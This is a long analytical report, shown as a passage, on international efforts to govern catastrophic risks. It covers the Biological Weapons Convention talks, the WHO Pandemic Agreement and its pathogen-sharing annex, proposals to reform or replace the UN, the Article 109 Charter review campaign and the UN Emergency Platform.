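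The draft would change the BWC's secretariat sooner. The secretariat, called the Implementation Support Unit, has four full-time posts, while the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban has a staff of about 500. The chairman proposed seven posts, along with one new mechanism to review science and another to organise help for poorer members.

The group missed its 2025 target. Its December session that year ended with about half the text agreed, after Iran repeatedly reopened points without support from any other delegation. Russia had also blocked substantive annual meetings of BWC members since 2022 by objecting to the rules on observers.

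By the end of the August 2026 session, delegations had agreed on 93.5% of the text at least provisionally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates how close the negotiations are to a deal, because the hardest passages are settled last and no delegation is bound by its agreement to one part until all have accepted the whole. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, remained optimistic but warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". The final session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026.

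The United States, like Iran and Russia, had objections. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records its delegation querying the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. The United States was also the only state to oppose taking money from donors outside the BWC, such as the European Union, for the fund that would help poorer countries.

Exports may be the most difficult subject. Article X of the BWC promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and materials for peaceful purposes. Some importing countries want a way to challenge refusals to sell, while exporting countries want the final decision on anything that might help someone make a weapon. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the exporters' position as a defence of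 "sovereign authority". The importers see the refusals as unfair, so the same paragraph of the draft raises both sovereignty and fairness.

### An AI system to check compliance

At the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump unexpectedly announced that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Trench's specialist commentary *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) notes that he spent less than two minutes on the subject and offered little substance, and that the speech seemed to reverse more than two decades of American opposition to verification. Fluegel's commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025), urges BWC members to use the political opening rather than dwell on the details.

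AI could plausibly help by comparing a state's declarations with its scientific papers, its equipment purchases and satellite images of its facilities, and flagging discrepancies for experts to examine. But BWC members have no legal duty to make detailed declarations, and secret laboratories don't publish their work. An accused state would also ask who had trained the system and what evidence supported its finding. Someone would then have to visit the site to settle the matter, so AI might make inspectors more efficient without removing the need for them.

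The United States raised questions about legal duties in August 2026, which suggests that it had not accepted a binding inspection system. A voluntary system would be consistent with both the speech and those questions, but it would depend on suspect states choosing to take part.

### Health rules before and after COVID-19

Governments have accepted more binding rules on outbreaks than on biological weapons. Under the International Health Regulations, which WHO members rewrote in 2005 after SARS, a state must assess a suspicious outbreak within 48 hours. If the outbreak could become an international emergency, the state must notify the WHO within another 24 hours. The WHO can act on unofficial reports and ask the government concerned to confirm them. But it can only recommend measures, and its staff need permission to enter a country.

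COVID-19 exposed these limits. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but many governments took few precautions until March. Many also closed their borders against its advice. An international team studying the origins of the virus did not reach Wuhan until January 2021. That May an independent panel led by two former heads of government, Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, recommended giving the WHO new powers to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and to visit sites at short notice.

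Member states gave the WHO neither power in that form. In June 2024 they agreed on milder amendments to the regulations, which added a "pandemic emergency" as the highest level of alert. The amendments also require each state to name an authority to carry out the rules, and members promised to cooperate on finance and access to medical products. The amendments came into force for most members on 19 September 2025.

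COVID-19 therefore did lead to binding rules through the existing health regulations, which bind every member that does not opt out in time.

### The vote on the Pandemic Agreement

WHO members began work on a pandemic treaty on 1 December 2021, at a special session of the World Health Assembly, the WHO's decision-making body. The week before, South Africa had reported the Omicron variant, and other countries had responded by banning travellers from southern Africa. Many African governments concluded that they had been punished for being open. They had also seen richer countries buy most of the early vaccines. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

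The negotiators were supposed to finish by May 2024 but needed an extra year. Slovakia, whose prime minister opposed the agreement, demanded a vote. On 19 May 2025, a committee of the Assembly approved the text by 124 votes to none. Eleven states abstained, among them Russia, Iran, Israel, Italy and Poland, and about 60 of the WHO's 194 members did not vote. The full Assembly adopted the agreement by consensus the next day.

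The WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but it will not take effect until 60 states have ratified it. States that ratify it would have to plan how to prevent and detect outbreaks, including diseases that pass from animals to people. They would also have to protect and train health workers, help spread vaccine production across more regions, support a supply network run through the WHO, and try to maintain or increase spending on preparedness. Many of these duties apply only "as appropriate" or within a state's laws and means, so a government could ratify the agreement and change fairly little.

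The drafters addressed the fear that the WHO would take over national policy. Under Article 22, nothing in the agreement lets the WHO direct a state's laws or policies, or require it to ban travellers, order vaccinations or impose lockdowns. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, acknowledges this clause. It objects instead to Canada's own procedure for approving treaties, which would let the cabinet ratify the agreement without a vote in parliament.

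### Samples in return for vaccines

The Assembly adopted the agreement without its annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS). Governments cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they have agreed on the annex.

The dispute goes back at least to 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO laboratories. It objected that foreign companies could use its samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Other governments wanted the samples to track a virus that might start a pandemic. In 2011 WHO members settled the dispute, but only for pandemic influenza. Under the agreement, countries share viruses, and companies that use them sign contracts promising vaccines, money or other help.

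PABS would extend the exchange to other pathogens. A country that found a dangerous new virus would quickly share samples and its genetic sequence. In return, under Article 12 of the agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of the relevant vaccines, tests and medicines as they made them during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices. For example, a company making 50 million vaccine doses a month would set aside 10 million and donate at least 5 million of those.

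Negotiators still have to decide which companies must take part and how to hold them to their promises. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want to let people download sequences anonymously. Developing countries object that they can't claim vaccines from a company without knowing that it used their data. The argument for open access is speed. Scientists posted the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on an open website in January 2020, and vaccine developers started work within days. Requiring users to register need not cause much delay, but negotiating each use separately could.

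The African Group has proposed leaving samples and data under the control of states or regions. UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*, which relays a report by Health Policy Watch, explains that a manufacturer would need one agreement with a country or regional hub for the data and another with the WHO on sharing benefits. This would strengthen African governments' bargaining position, but it could cause delays in an emergency if a company had to deal with several hubs.

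The negotiators missed their first deadline, the World Health Assembly of May 2026, and members extended the talks by up to a year. The seventh round, in July, ended without a breakthrough. In September delegations were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases could take part. Some saw no reason to hurry over such basic questions, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries.

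The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told delegates at the ninth round of negotiations that the real deadline was the next pandemic. The round ended on 13 November without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as the Assembly of May 2027, with further rounds due from January to March. Even if negotiators meet that target, 60 states will still have to ratify the agreement, which does not yet bind any state almost five years after the decision to negotiate it.

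### Why the United States left

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO and stop taking part in the pandemic talks. In the order, he criticised the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its vulnerability to political influence from member states, and complained that the United States paid far more than China. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, after a year's notice.

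In July 2025 the American government separately rejected the amended health regulations, a step that required only a letter. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the amendments were vague and could let the WHO influence American health policy. They were objecting on grounds of sovereignty, although WHO recommendations remain non-binding under the amended rules.

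The WHO lost its largest donor, and the Pandemic Agreement lost the home country of several of the biggest vaccine makers. PABS would rely on contracts with manufacturers, so an American company could in principle still sign one. But the American government could discourage companies from signing, or keep their vaccines in the country during an emergency.

### Sovereignty, money, patents and fairness

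The objections to the pandemic rules are easier to judge separately.

| Objection | Who has raised it | What it concerns | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The WHO could dictate national health policy | The United States, Slovakia's prime minister and campaigners in several countries | Sovereignty | Article 22 rules this out, but the United States has left |
| The United States pays too much | The United States | Money | Unresolved; the United States has left |
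| Poorer countries cannot afford the new duties | Many developing countries | Money | Promises of cooperation, but no fixed contributions |
| Companies might have to give up patents or know-how | Countries with large drug industries | Patents | Transfers of technology only on mutually agreed terms |
| Countries would share pathogens without being sure of getting vaccines | The African Group, Indonesia and others | Fairness | Still open in the PABS annex |

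In 2025, negotiators agreed on wording that settled the sovereignty objection for most governments. The states still negotiating are stuck mainly on fairness and on what companies would owe in return for samples. The United States is held back by concerns about sovereignty and money, and by distrust of the WHO.

Sovereignty was still important, because it had already limited what governments were willing to negotiate. The panel's proposal for visits at short notice would have reduced states' control of their territory the most, and it never became a rule that anyone could reject. The African Group's plan also relies on sovereignty, because its members are using their control over what leaves their territory to bargain for vaccines. A reliable supply might persuade them to loosen that control.

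## Proposals for a new world body and the steps that would bring it in

The Pandemic Agreement will not let the WHO give governments orders, even if it comes into force. Some reformers first design a world body that could give such orders, and then ask what might lead states to accept it.

*Global Governance for Civilisational Crises* (Waslekar and Futehally, 2024) proposes a Global Governance Grid of three bodies that would be associated with the UN but work independently. *A Renewed World Organization for the 21st Century* (Bummel, 2018) proposes rebuilding the UN around a world parliament. Bummel campaigns for this idea as head of the group Democracy Without Borders. Lopez-Claros and colleagues want a General Assembly that can pass laws. In the introduction to *Planet in Peril* (2022), the historian Michael Bess expects a federal UN to grow out of many small reforms.

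| Design | Who decides | What binds states | How it is enforced | Order of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Governance Grid (Waslekar and Futehally) | A Leaders Panel elected by the General Assembly | The panel's resolutions on threats to human survival | Publicity and public pressure | A worldwide campaign first; the Grid perhaps in 25 to 30 years |
| Renewed world organisation (Bummel) | The General Assembly and a world parliament together | Laws that both pass by very large majorities | A world court, and a security committee that can order sanctions or force | Advisory parliament, review conference, reform treaty |
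| Reformed or replaced UN (Lopez-Claros and colleagues) | A General Assembly with legislative powers and more proportional representation | Its laws and the rulings of world courts | Courts whose jurisdiction no member can refuse | Coalition of willing states, draft Charter, conference; a new organisation if the veto blocks change |
| Federal UN (Bess) | UN bodies with weighted voting | Decisions on global matters such as military security | Economic sanctions and collective military force | Successive small reforms, ending around 2150 |

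### A panel that governments may not nominate

Waslekar and Futehally think the Security Council is badly suited to slow-building dangers, because it mostly reacts to conflicts that have begun or are about to. The UN's specialised agencies deal with such dangers, but states use them to bargain for their own interests. The Leaders Panel would deal only with threats to human survival, such as nuclear war, pandemics and the misuse of AI. Its members would serve as individuals, and governments could not nominate them. The UN Secretary-General, the president of a new parliamentary assembly, judges of the International Court of Justice and Nobel laureates would nominate candidates instead.

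Governments would still have a good deal of control. The General Assembly, where only governments vote, would elect the panel. Two of the four kinds of nominator, the Secretary-General and the court's judges, also owe their posts to governments. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, where the veto applies, and the two bodies elect the judges. Waslekar and Futehally complain that the heads of international organisations are obliged to the countries that put them forward. Their rule would make it harder to push a national candidate openly, but a large state could still trade favours for votes.

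The source of the panel's authority is also unclear. Its resolutions are supposed to bind states, but the Assembly cannot give it that power because the Assembly itself can only make recommendations, except on the UN's budget and other internal business. States would have to grant the authority in a new treaty or an amended Charter, and the proposal sets out neither.

If a state ignored the panel, the panel would publicly name the countries and leaders standing in the way and encourage civil society groups to put pressure on them. This can work where voters or trading partners can act on what they learn. It would have done little to stop North Korea, which built its bomb under much heavier pressure. The panel would also need to know who was at fault, and it would have no inspectors. It could denounce a government that openly tested a weapon, but it would have had no way to find the Soviet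 germ-weapons plants. Without a treaty behind it, the Leaders Panel would in practice belong to the informal phase, as an expert body that governments could ignore.

The Grid's third body, a Conflict Resolution Forum, would help states look for common ground, and a country harmed by a dispute between two others could bring the case. The forum could start more easily because it would not give verdicts. But Waslekar and Futehally also want the new arrangement to replace the Security Council, and that would need the consent of all five permanent members.

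They admit that it would be naive to expect the great powers to allow this, so their first step is a public movement. By their count, almost two thirds of countries take no part in the race for weapons of mass destruction, and those countries would lead the campaign. They take hope from the end of apartheid and of the European empires. But people living under those systems could strike, vote or rebel against them, whereas people threatened by another country's nuclear weapons cannot put that kind of pressure on its government.

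### A parliament first

Bummel gives a more definite order of steps. The General Assembly would first create an advisory assembly of parliamentarians under Article 22 of the Charter, which lets it set up subsidiary bodies. No state could veto its creation. The parliamentarians would then press from inside the UN for a Charter review conference, which would draft one Comprehensive Reform Treaty to amend the Charter and every other relevant treaty. When he wrote, more than 1,500 current and former members of parliament had endorsed the campaign for the advisory assembly.

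He wants a parliament partly because votes in the General Assembly are so out of proportion to population. The 128 least populous UN members held two thirds of the votes but had only about 8.4% of the world's people, while the ten most populous had nearly 60% of the people and 5.2% of the votes. Large states have an obvious reason to refuse binding laws from the Assembly, even if they would accept them from a body that counted their citizens more fairly.

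In the finished organisation, each country would have at least two seats in the parliament, and the rest would be allocated by population. By Bummel's figures, the parliament would have 796 seats, including about 85 for China, 74 for India and 21 for the United States. A law would need a majority of three quarters or four fifths in both the parliament and the General Assembly. It would lapse if a quarter of national parliaments objected within nine months.

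Under a four-fifths rule, the delegates from China, India and the United States could block a law if they all voted against it. The other 616 delegates would fall short of the 637 votes required, though they would have enough to meet the three-quarters threshold of 597. Bummel hopes delegates will vote with their political group rather than their country, and suggests secret ballots to protect them. Delegates from one-party states might still find it hard to vote against their governments.

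A Joint Security Committee would replace the Security Council. The General Assembly would fill 20 of its 30 seats and the parliament would fill 10. Any 20 members could order sanctions or military force, and either chamber could repeal the order by a simple majority. Permanent members would lose the legal protection they now have, but using force against a nuclear power would carry the same risk of a major war with or without a veto.

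The plan's funding figures are also inconsistent. Bummel asks each state to contribute 0.75% of its national income and estimates that this would have raised about $60 billion on 2016 figures. World income was then roughly $76 trillion, and 0.75% of that is about $570 billion, more than ten times what the whole UN system received in 2015. Raising $60 billion would take a rate of about 0.08%. Governments might well accept the lower rate and refuse the higher one, so the disagreement over who pays could be modest or enormous.

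The advisory assembly is the most practical of the three steps. The General Assembly could create it by a simple majority, though funding it from the UN budget would take a two-thirds majority. The second step is harder than Bummel assumes. He relies on the simple-majority rule that the Charter set for the Assembly's 1955 session, but calling a conference now takes a two-thirds majority, or 129 states instead of 97.

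All five permanent members would then have to ratify the reform treaty. Bummel argues that they could not stop the conference from meeting or adopting a text, and that by then they would find the momentum hard to resist. The European Parliament offers some support for starting with an advisory body. It began in 1952 as an assembly of national parliamentarians with few powers, and voters have elected it directly since 1979. But member governments had to agree to each treaty that gave it more power. They had also accepted a supranational High Authority before the assembly first met, whereas a UN parliament would have to persuade governments to accept one.

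### Setting the voting rule before the reforms

Most of these plans leave the final voting rule to the conference that negotiates the reforms. A 2024 essay in the journal *Sustainability* instead proposes settling the decision procedure before any reform. States might agree more easily on a fair rule before they know which proposals they will win or lose under it. The great powers did something similar for their own benefit in 1944 and 1945, fixing the Security Council's voting formula at Yalta before the smaller states arrived in San Francisco.

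The difficulty is that governments can often guess how a rule will affect them. India would gain from counting people, Luxembourg from counting states, and the United States from counting money. Governments would also need a way to adopt the first rule. One state could block it if they required consensus, and if they voted, the losers could say they had never accepted the method.

The proposed Global Resilience Council avoids part of this argument by starting with a narrower task. The Brussels-based Foundation for Global Governance and Sustainability has promoted it as a counterpart to the Security Council for non-military threats such as pandemics and climate change. The General Assembly could create the council on its own authority, as it did the Human Rights Council in 2006. Like that body, it could make recommendations and embarrass governments but could not bind them. Making its decisions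 binding, as the Security Council's can be, would require a Charter amendment with the same five ratifications.

### Reform, drift or disaster

Lopez-Claros and colleagues describe three ways the coming decades might go. In what they call the rational trajectory, far-sighted leaders see several crises approaching and persuade most governments to call a Charter review conference. The permanent members go along because of the momentum. Before the new institutions gain binding powers, governments spend a period on mutual disarmament and confidence-building, and poorer states receive training and money to prepare for their new duties.

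In the second scenario, governments drift, making small improvements to the UN without changing its structure. Lopez-Claros and colleagues call this course "hopelessly optimistic", though its supporters usually call it realistic, because it assumes that the present system is stable enough to survive climate change, nuclear proliferation and financial crises with minor repairs. The third scenario, which they most want to avoid, is rebuilding after a world war or an environmental collapse.

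The first scenario requires governments to act on forecasts, and the cases since 1945 give only limited reason to expect that they will. Governments did restrict CFCs before scientists had fully explained the ozone hole, but the ozone treaty cost little and did not change the UN's structure. For a first success on which to build trust, Lopez-Claros and colleagues suggest a binding limit on greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, with legal duties shared fairly among countries. They saw the unanimous adoption of the Paris Agreement in 2015 as a sign that governments were ready. However, each state chooses its own target under that agreement, and the United States has since left it twice. Coal and steel were a better starting point for Europe because each of the six governments could expect to benefit directly.

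Bess relies less on any single success. He imagines reforms accumulating over more than a century. Existing governments would still run most of people's affairs, and the UN would handle only matters such as military security, climate change and dangerous technologies. Each reform would bring some benefit before the whole structure was in place. Partial failures, such as a nuclear accident or an engineered pandemic, would push governments towards the next step.

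Phased reform is more believable than a single grand conference, but it takes longer. In 2022 Bess thought that machines with a broad range of human abilities might be three to five decades away, which now looks too long. A plan that matures in 2150 suits dangers that grow gradually. It also assumes that each failure will be small enough to learn from.

### Replacing the United Nations

If a permanent member refuses to ratify a reformed Charter, Lopez-Claros and colleagues propose that a majority of governments hold a separate conference and found a new organisation. Once it had more money than the UN, the new organisation could propose a merger and take over the secretariat and the specialised agencies. Reluctant governments could join or stay out. States would move across gradually, as they did from the League of Nations to the UN.

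The League of Nations is not a close precedent for replacing the UN. The great powers founded the UN themselves, and the League's members dissolved the League in 1946, when the UN was already operating. A replacement created to escape the veto would probably begin without some of the most powerful states. The five permanent members pay about half of the UN's regular budget, so a new body without them could not easily become richer than the UN.

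The new organisation would also face a legal problem while its members stayed in the UN. Under Article 103 of the Charter, a state's duties to the UN override its duties under any other treaty. If the Security Council ordered one thing and the new organisation another, the Council's order would come first. Members could avoid the conflict by leaving the UN, but they would give up their vote in the General Assembly and their part in an organisation that still included the nuclear powers.

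The plan may be more useful as a threat. Lopez-Claros and colleagues think that a realistic prospect of exclusion could persuade the permanent members to accept a reformed Charter. Such a threat works only if the states making it would carry it out. European governments considered building a rival satellite system in the 1960s, but the US government knew they lacked the rockets. A group of states with large economies could make a more credible threat about trade or finance than about security, because many of them depend on American protection.

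### Landmines and war crimes: starting without the great powers

Lopez-Claros and colleagues argue that reform need not wait for the great powers, citing several agreements that campaign groups and like-minded governments achieved without those powers' initial consent. The best known are the Mine Ban Convention of 1997 and the Rome Statute of 1998, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC). The nuclear prohibition treaty of 2017 is another. Britain and France joined the first two, but the United States, Russia and China are party to neither.

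The mine ban was quick because its supporters left the UN talks, where any one state could block agreement. Canada invited willing governments to finish a treaty within about fourteen months, and they did. More than 160 states have joined, and members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The legal trade in anti-personnel mines has almost stopped, which suggests the treaty also influenced some states outside it.

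The treaty's limits became clear after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russian forces laid vast numbers of mines, and in 2024 the United States supplied some to Ukraine, which was a member of the treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they would leave, and their withdrawals had taken effect by the end of February 2026. These governments had accepted the ban for years while Russia stayed out, but changed their minds when they came to fear a Russian attack. No clause in the treaty could have removed that fear, because Russia was not a member.

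Unlike the mine treaty, the ICC has power over outsiders, because it can try a citizen of a non-member for crimes on a member's territory. In 2023 it issued a warrant for President Vladimir Putin over the war in Ukraine, and in 2024 one for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, over the war in Gaza. But the court has no police and relies on its members to make arrests. Mongolia received Putin in 2024 and Hungary received Netanyahu in 2025 without arresting them, although both countries were members and had a duty to do so. The United States responded to the court's investigations with sanctions on its judges and prosecutors.

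The ICC has been more effective against leaders whom no great power protects. In March 2025 the Philippines arrested its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, on an ICC warrant and sent him to The Hague. The country had left the court in 2019, but the ICC keeps its jurisdiction over crimes committed while a state was a member. The NPT has no comparable rule for holding a state to account after it leaves.

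American policy has also changed more than once. The United States initially opposed the court, but it let the Security Council refer the conflict in Darfur to it in 2005 and voted to refer Libya in 2011. Lopez-Claros and colleagues take this as evidence that an institution can begin without great powers and later win their support. The American sanctions of 2025 show that great powers can also withdraw that support, particularly when the court pursues their own citizens or allies.

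Whether a coalition can reduce a shared catastrophic risk depends on which countries the danger comes from. A country that clears its own minefields protects its own people, whatever other governments do. Laboratory safety is partly similar. A dangerous leak could begin in any country with suitable laboratories, so a treaty among a hundred of them would cover many possible sources. But a nuclear treaty without the nine nuclear-armed states would leave all of the weapons in place. A coalition on advanced AI would likewise achieve little directly without the countries where the leading developers work, unless its members controlled something those developers needed.

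### The campaign for a review conference

An organised campaign now supports reform through the UN Charter. According to *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* (Bellion-Jourdan, 2026), the idea took shape at a meeting of civil society groups in Nairobi in 2024. Global Challenges Foundation's *Article 109 coalition launches at UNGA* (2025) announced the launch of the Article 109 coalition in New York that September. The foundation supports the coalition, and Democracy Without Borders reported a further $1 million grant from the Minderoo Foundation of Andrew Forrest, an Australian businessman.

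The coalition calls for a conference but doesn't say what it should decide. *Article 109*, by PeaceNexus, another of the coalition's backers, describes the aim as making Charter renewal a normal idea "without prescribing specific institutional outcomes". Leaving this open lets states with incompatible plans support the same first step. *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter*, by the Global Governance Forum, sets out a timetable in which a group of friendly states grows during 2026, followed by a General Assembly resolution in 2027 and a conference opening in 2030.

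The coalition's supporters often speak of a broken promise. Justin Haner's Truthdig article *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter* (2026) claims that the smaller states signed in 1945 on condition that a review conference would meet within ten years. The Charter required the Assembly only to consider holding one.

Several governments have spoken in favour of a review, with different degrees of commitment.

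| Government | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, India and South Africa | November 2024 | Their leaders jointly called for Charter reform, including a review conference under Article 109 |
| Kazakhstan and The Gambia | September 2025 | Endorsed the use of Article 109 |
| Romania | Mid-2026 | Called in the General Assembly for states to invoke Article 109 |
| Germany | Mid-2026 | Called the initiative interesting |
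| Japan | September 2026 | Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said the Charter should be reviewed |
| Kyrgyzstan | September 2026 | President Sadyr Japarov proposed new permanent seats and voluntary limits on the veto |

The first six governments in the table have clearly asked for a conference or endorsed the article that provides for one. To call one, they would need 123 more votes in the General Assembly and nine votes in the Security Council. Truthdig counts 148 countries that called for UN reform in September 2025, but a government can want a cheaper secretariat or a larger Council without wanting a general review of the Charter. Former leaders have been more willing to commit themselves. The campaign's website, Article 109 (2026), reports that Club de Madrid called for a review conference in June to "rebalance power".

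The supporters disagree about which changes to make. Brazil, India, Germany and Japan have long sought permanent seats, which some of their neighbours have long opposed. The African Union wants new permanent members to have a veto for as long as the existing ones do, while many other reformers want to limit or abolish it. Japarov's plan, as reported in Zerkalo.az's *Жапаров предложил реформировать Совет Безопасности ООН*, would give Africa two permanent seats and Latin America one. He also wants permanent members to voluntarily refrain from vetoes when the Council considers a state that persistently ignores UN decisions. He intends to submit the proposals formally after Kyrgyzstan joins the Security Council on 1 January 2027.

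Ryan (2026), in *Reviewing the UN Charter*, makes the most careful case for a conference. He accepts that any permanent member could take part for years and then decline to ratify the result. But he argues that the gradual route has the same flaw, because ordinary amendments need the same five ratifications. He adds that talks on enlarging the Security Council have produced no agreed package since 2009. He therefore looks for results that need no ratification. Governments there could reaffirm the rarely applied rule that a party to a dispute must abstain from Council votes on its peaceful settlement. They could also build on a 2022 decision under which the Assembly debates each veto within ten working days.

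Such results would belong to the informal phase, even though they would come from a conference meant to redesign institutions. They could make a veto more embarrassing, but they would not stop it. Some states that want reform also fear that other governments would use a conference to weaken existing commitments on human rights and gender equality. Ryan points out that the ratification rule, which protects the permanent members, would also make it hard to write such a change into the Charter. The rule would not prevent the conference from issuing a declaration that weakened those commitments.

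Bellion-Jourdan, who advises negotiators, thinks the effort that began in 1955 failed partly because governments argued about the veto and the Cold War before agreeing on how to negotiate. He recommends working on the design of the talks early, so that even sceptical states can support the process. At the 2024 Summit of the Future, Russia complained that delegations had never sat down together to negotiate the final declaration paragraph by paragraph. A better process would have removed that complaint, though Russia might still have objected on other grounds.

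The strongest resistance is to the proposed outcome. At a Security Council debate in May 2026, an American official criticised international institutions driven by a "transnationalism that seeks to dissolve individual State sovereignty", according to the United Nations' *Amid Relentless Conflict, Crisis, UN Remains Beacon of Hope*. China had called the debate to promote respect for the Charter, but that does not mean China would agree to change it. Secretary-General António Guterres told the same meeting that no reform could substitute for political will.

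The General Assembly's new president, Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, supports reform but has distanced himself from anything on the scale of 1945. "We are not doing the San Francisco conference," he said in September (ETV Bharat, *UN Reforms Must Be 'Meaningful' To Make It 'Fit For Future'*, 2026). In early November, less than two months before the campaign's target year for an Assembly resolution, Ryan was still urging governments to begin the diplomatic groundwork.

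## The UN Emergency Platform: a modest version put to governments

The campaign for a review conference wants governments to reopen the whole Charter. Secretary-General António Guterres had already asked them for something much smaller, an Emergency Platform. It would have let him immediately convene governments, UN agencies, development banks and companies in a worldwide emergency, under procedures prepared in advance. It would have had no power to give states orders and no fund of its own. The proposal tested whether governments would accept a platform that covered every kind of global shock but had little authority. In September 2024 they adopted a text that left the platform out.

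### Permission to call a meeting

The idea came out of the pandemic. In a September 2020 declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary, governments promised to prepare better for crises in health and other fields. Guterres responded a year later with *Our Common Agenda*, which proposed changes across the UN's work, including a platform that would start automatically in any sufficiently large crisis, whatever its cause.

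The details followed in the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023). According to Kosolapova, this was one of the first two of eleven policy briefs that Guterres planned in preparation for the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders in September 2024.

The brief defined a complex global shock as an event that severely disrupts life for a large share of the world's people and has knock-on effects in several sectors. Its recent examples were COVID-19 and the sharp rise in the cost of living in 2022. It listed climate disasters, pandemics, the release of a biological agent, interruptions to trade or finance, cyberattacks, events in outer space and unforeseen events as things that might cause future shocks. The list did not name nuclear war or advanced AI, though the last category could include both.

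Guterres argued that existing bodies each deal with one part of a crisis. The WHO can respond to a virus, but it has no authority over the debts and food shortages that follow. Earlier crises had led governments to repair single parts of the system. The G20 began holding summits of heads of government during the 2008 financial crisis, and the WHO set up an emergencies programme in 2016 after Ebola. The platform would have put a general procedure in place before the next crisis, while nobody yet knew which countries that crisis would hurt most.

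The Secretary-General alone would decide when to start a platform. He would weigh how severe the crisis was, how far it reached, how many sectors it affected and whether an existing mechanism could cope, but the brief set no threshold for any of these. He would first consult the president of the General Assembly, the relevant national authorities or regional organisations, the agencies concerned and, "as appropriate", the president of the Security Council, but none of them could block his decision. In the brief, "automatically" meant that the Secretary-General would not need a new Assembly vote each time, not that a crisis would activate the platform by itself, as the word had suggested in 2021.

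Each platform would run for a fixed period, which the Secretary-General could extend for as long as he thought necessary. Specialists on loan from UN agencies would staff it. Participating governments, banks and companies would promise money or policy changes. The Secretary-General would report regularly to the Assembly.

The proposal placed extensive limits on a platform. It could not become a permanent body or take over the work of the Security Council, the Assembly or any agency. Each state would remain mainly responsible for helping people on its territory. Agencies would report to the Secretary-General on their part in the response but still answer to their governing boards.

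Participants were supposed to be accountable for their promises, but the brief named no penalty for breaking them. Hoffman (2024), in *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform*, gives the example of a 2016 summit where donors promised to send a quarter of humanitarian aid through local and national organisations by 2020. In recent years the share peaked at 4.5%.

Guterres had already done something similar without special permission. In April 2022 he set up a Global Crisis Response Group on food, energy and finance, with six heads of state and government as its champions. The Assembly welcomed the group a month later. He wanted the Summit of the Future to give him standing authority to do the same in later crises, so that he would not have to improvise a structure and seek support for it during an emergency.

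### Intrusion, duplication and discretion

According to the United Nations' own brief, governments initially saw value in the idea and mainly asked how it would start, who would belong, who would pay and how it would avoid duplicating other work. Hoffman found the most vocal supporters in western and northern Europe. The strongest critics came from China and the Group of 77 (G77), a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, but none seemed to reject the idea entirely. Much of the bargaining took place in closed consultations, so most objections are recorded by group rather than by country.

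Some developing countries feared intrusion and insisted that a platform respect both the Charter's rule against intervening in a state's domestic affairs and the interests of the affected country's government. The brief had already promised to respect sovereignty, but it did not require the affected government's consent to the Secretary-General's decision.

There was also a worry that a platform would never help poorer countries. Hoffman expected G77 members and China to argue that "complex global shock" really meant a shock that hurt rich countries. Debt and inflation had done disproportionate damage in poorer countries without prompting a comparable response. Some G77 members also wanted whoever caused a shock to pay for dealing with it, and critics pointed out that a platform without new money might change very little. A promise to respect sovereignty could not answer these objections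 about fairness and cost.

Other critics thought the platform would bypass existing bodies. UN agencies already coordinate relief, and a new layer might confuse the division of work. The Secretary-General would also choose which companies and campaign groups took part, and some developing countries suspected that most would have ties to richer countries. A G77 and China statement of 16 April 2024, which Raja reported for the Third World Network, warned that the summit must not "impose a fait accompli" or try to change what the General Assembly had already agreed. The statement was about the summit's outcome as a whole, but it expressed the same concern for the Assembly's authority.

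Critics objected to the Secretary-General's discretion on conflicting grounds. Some said he already had the authority to respond to such shocks, so the platform was unnecessary and might even weaken him by adding procedures. If he did not have that authority, they said, only a Charter amendment could give it to him. Others wanted fixed numerical triggers because a judgement by one official could be political. Guterres had avoided these, arguing that numbers could mislead. Critics also asked for a clear procedure for ending a platform and a full report to the Assembly afterwards. Governments also had reason to be cautious because a standing authority would pass to Secretaries-General they had not yet chosen.

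The fear of intrusion was strongest outside the negotiations. A hostile blog post by Häring (2024), *Emergency powers for the UN Secretary-General are quietly dropped from the Pact*, described the plan as a power to declare a global state of emergency. This was an exaggeration, because the Secretary-General could have declared that a crisis met the definition but could not have imposed any measure on a state. Häring also reports that Republican lawmakers in Washington called the plan an unacceptable limit on American sovereignty. By his account, the drafters had rewritten the passage before the lawmakers spoke to the press, so their protest alone cannot explain the change.

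### From standing authority to existing authority

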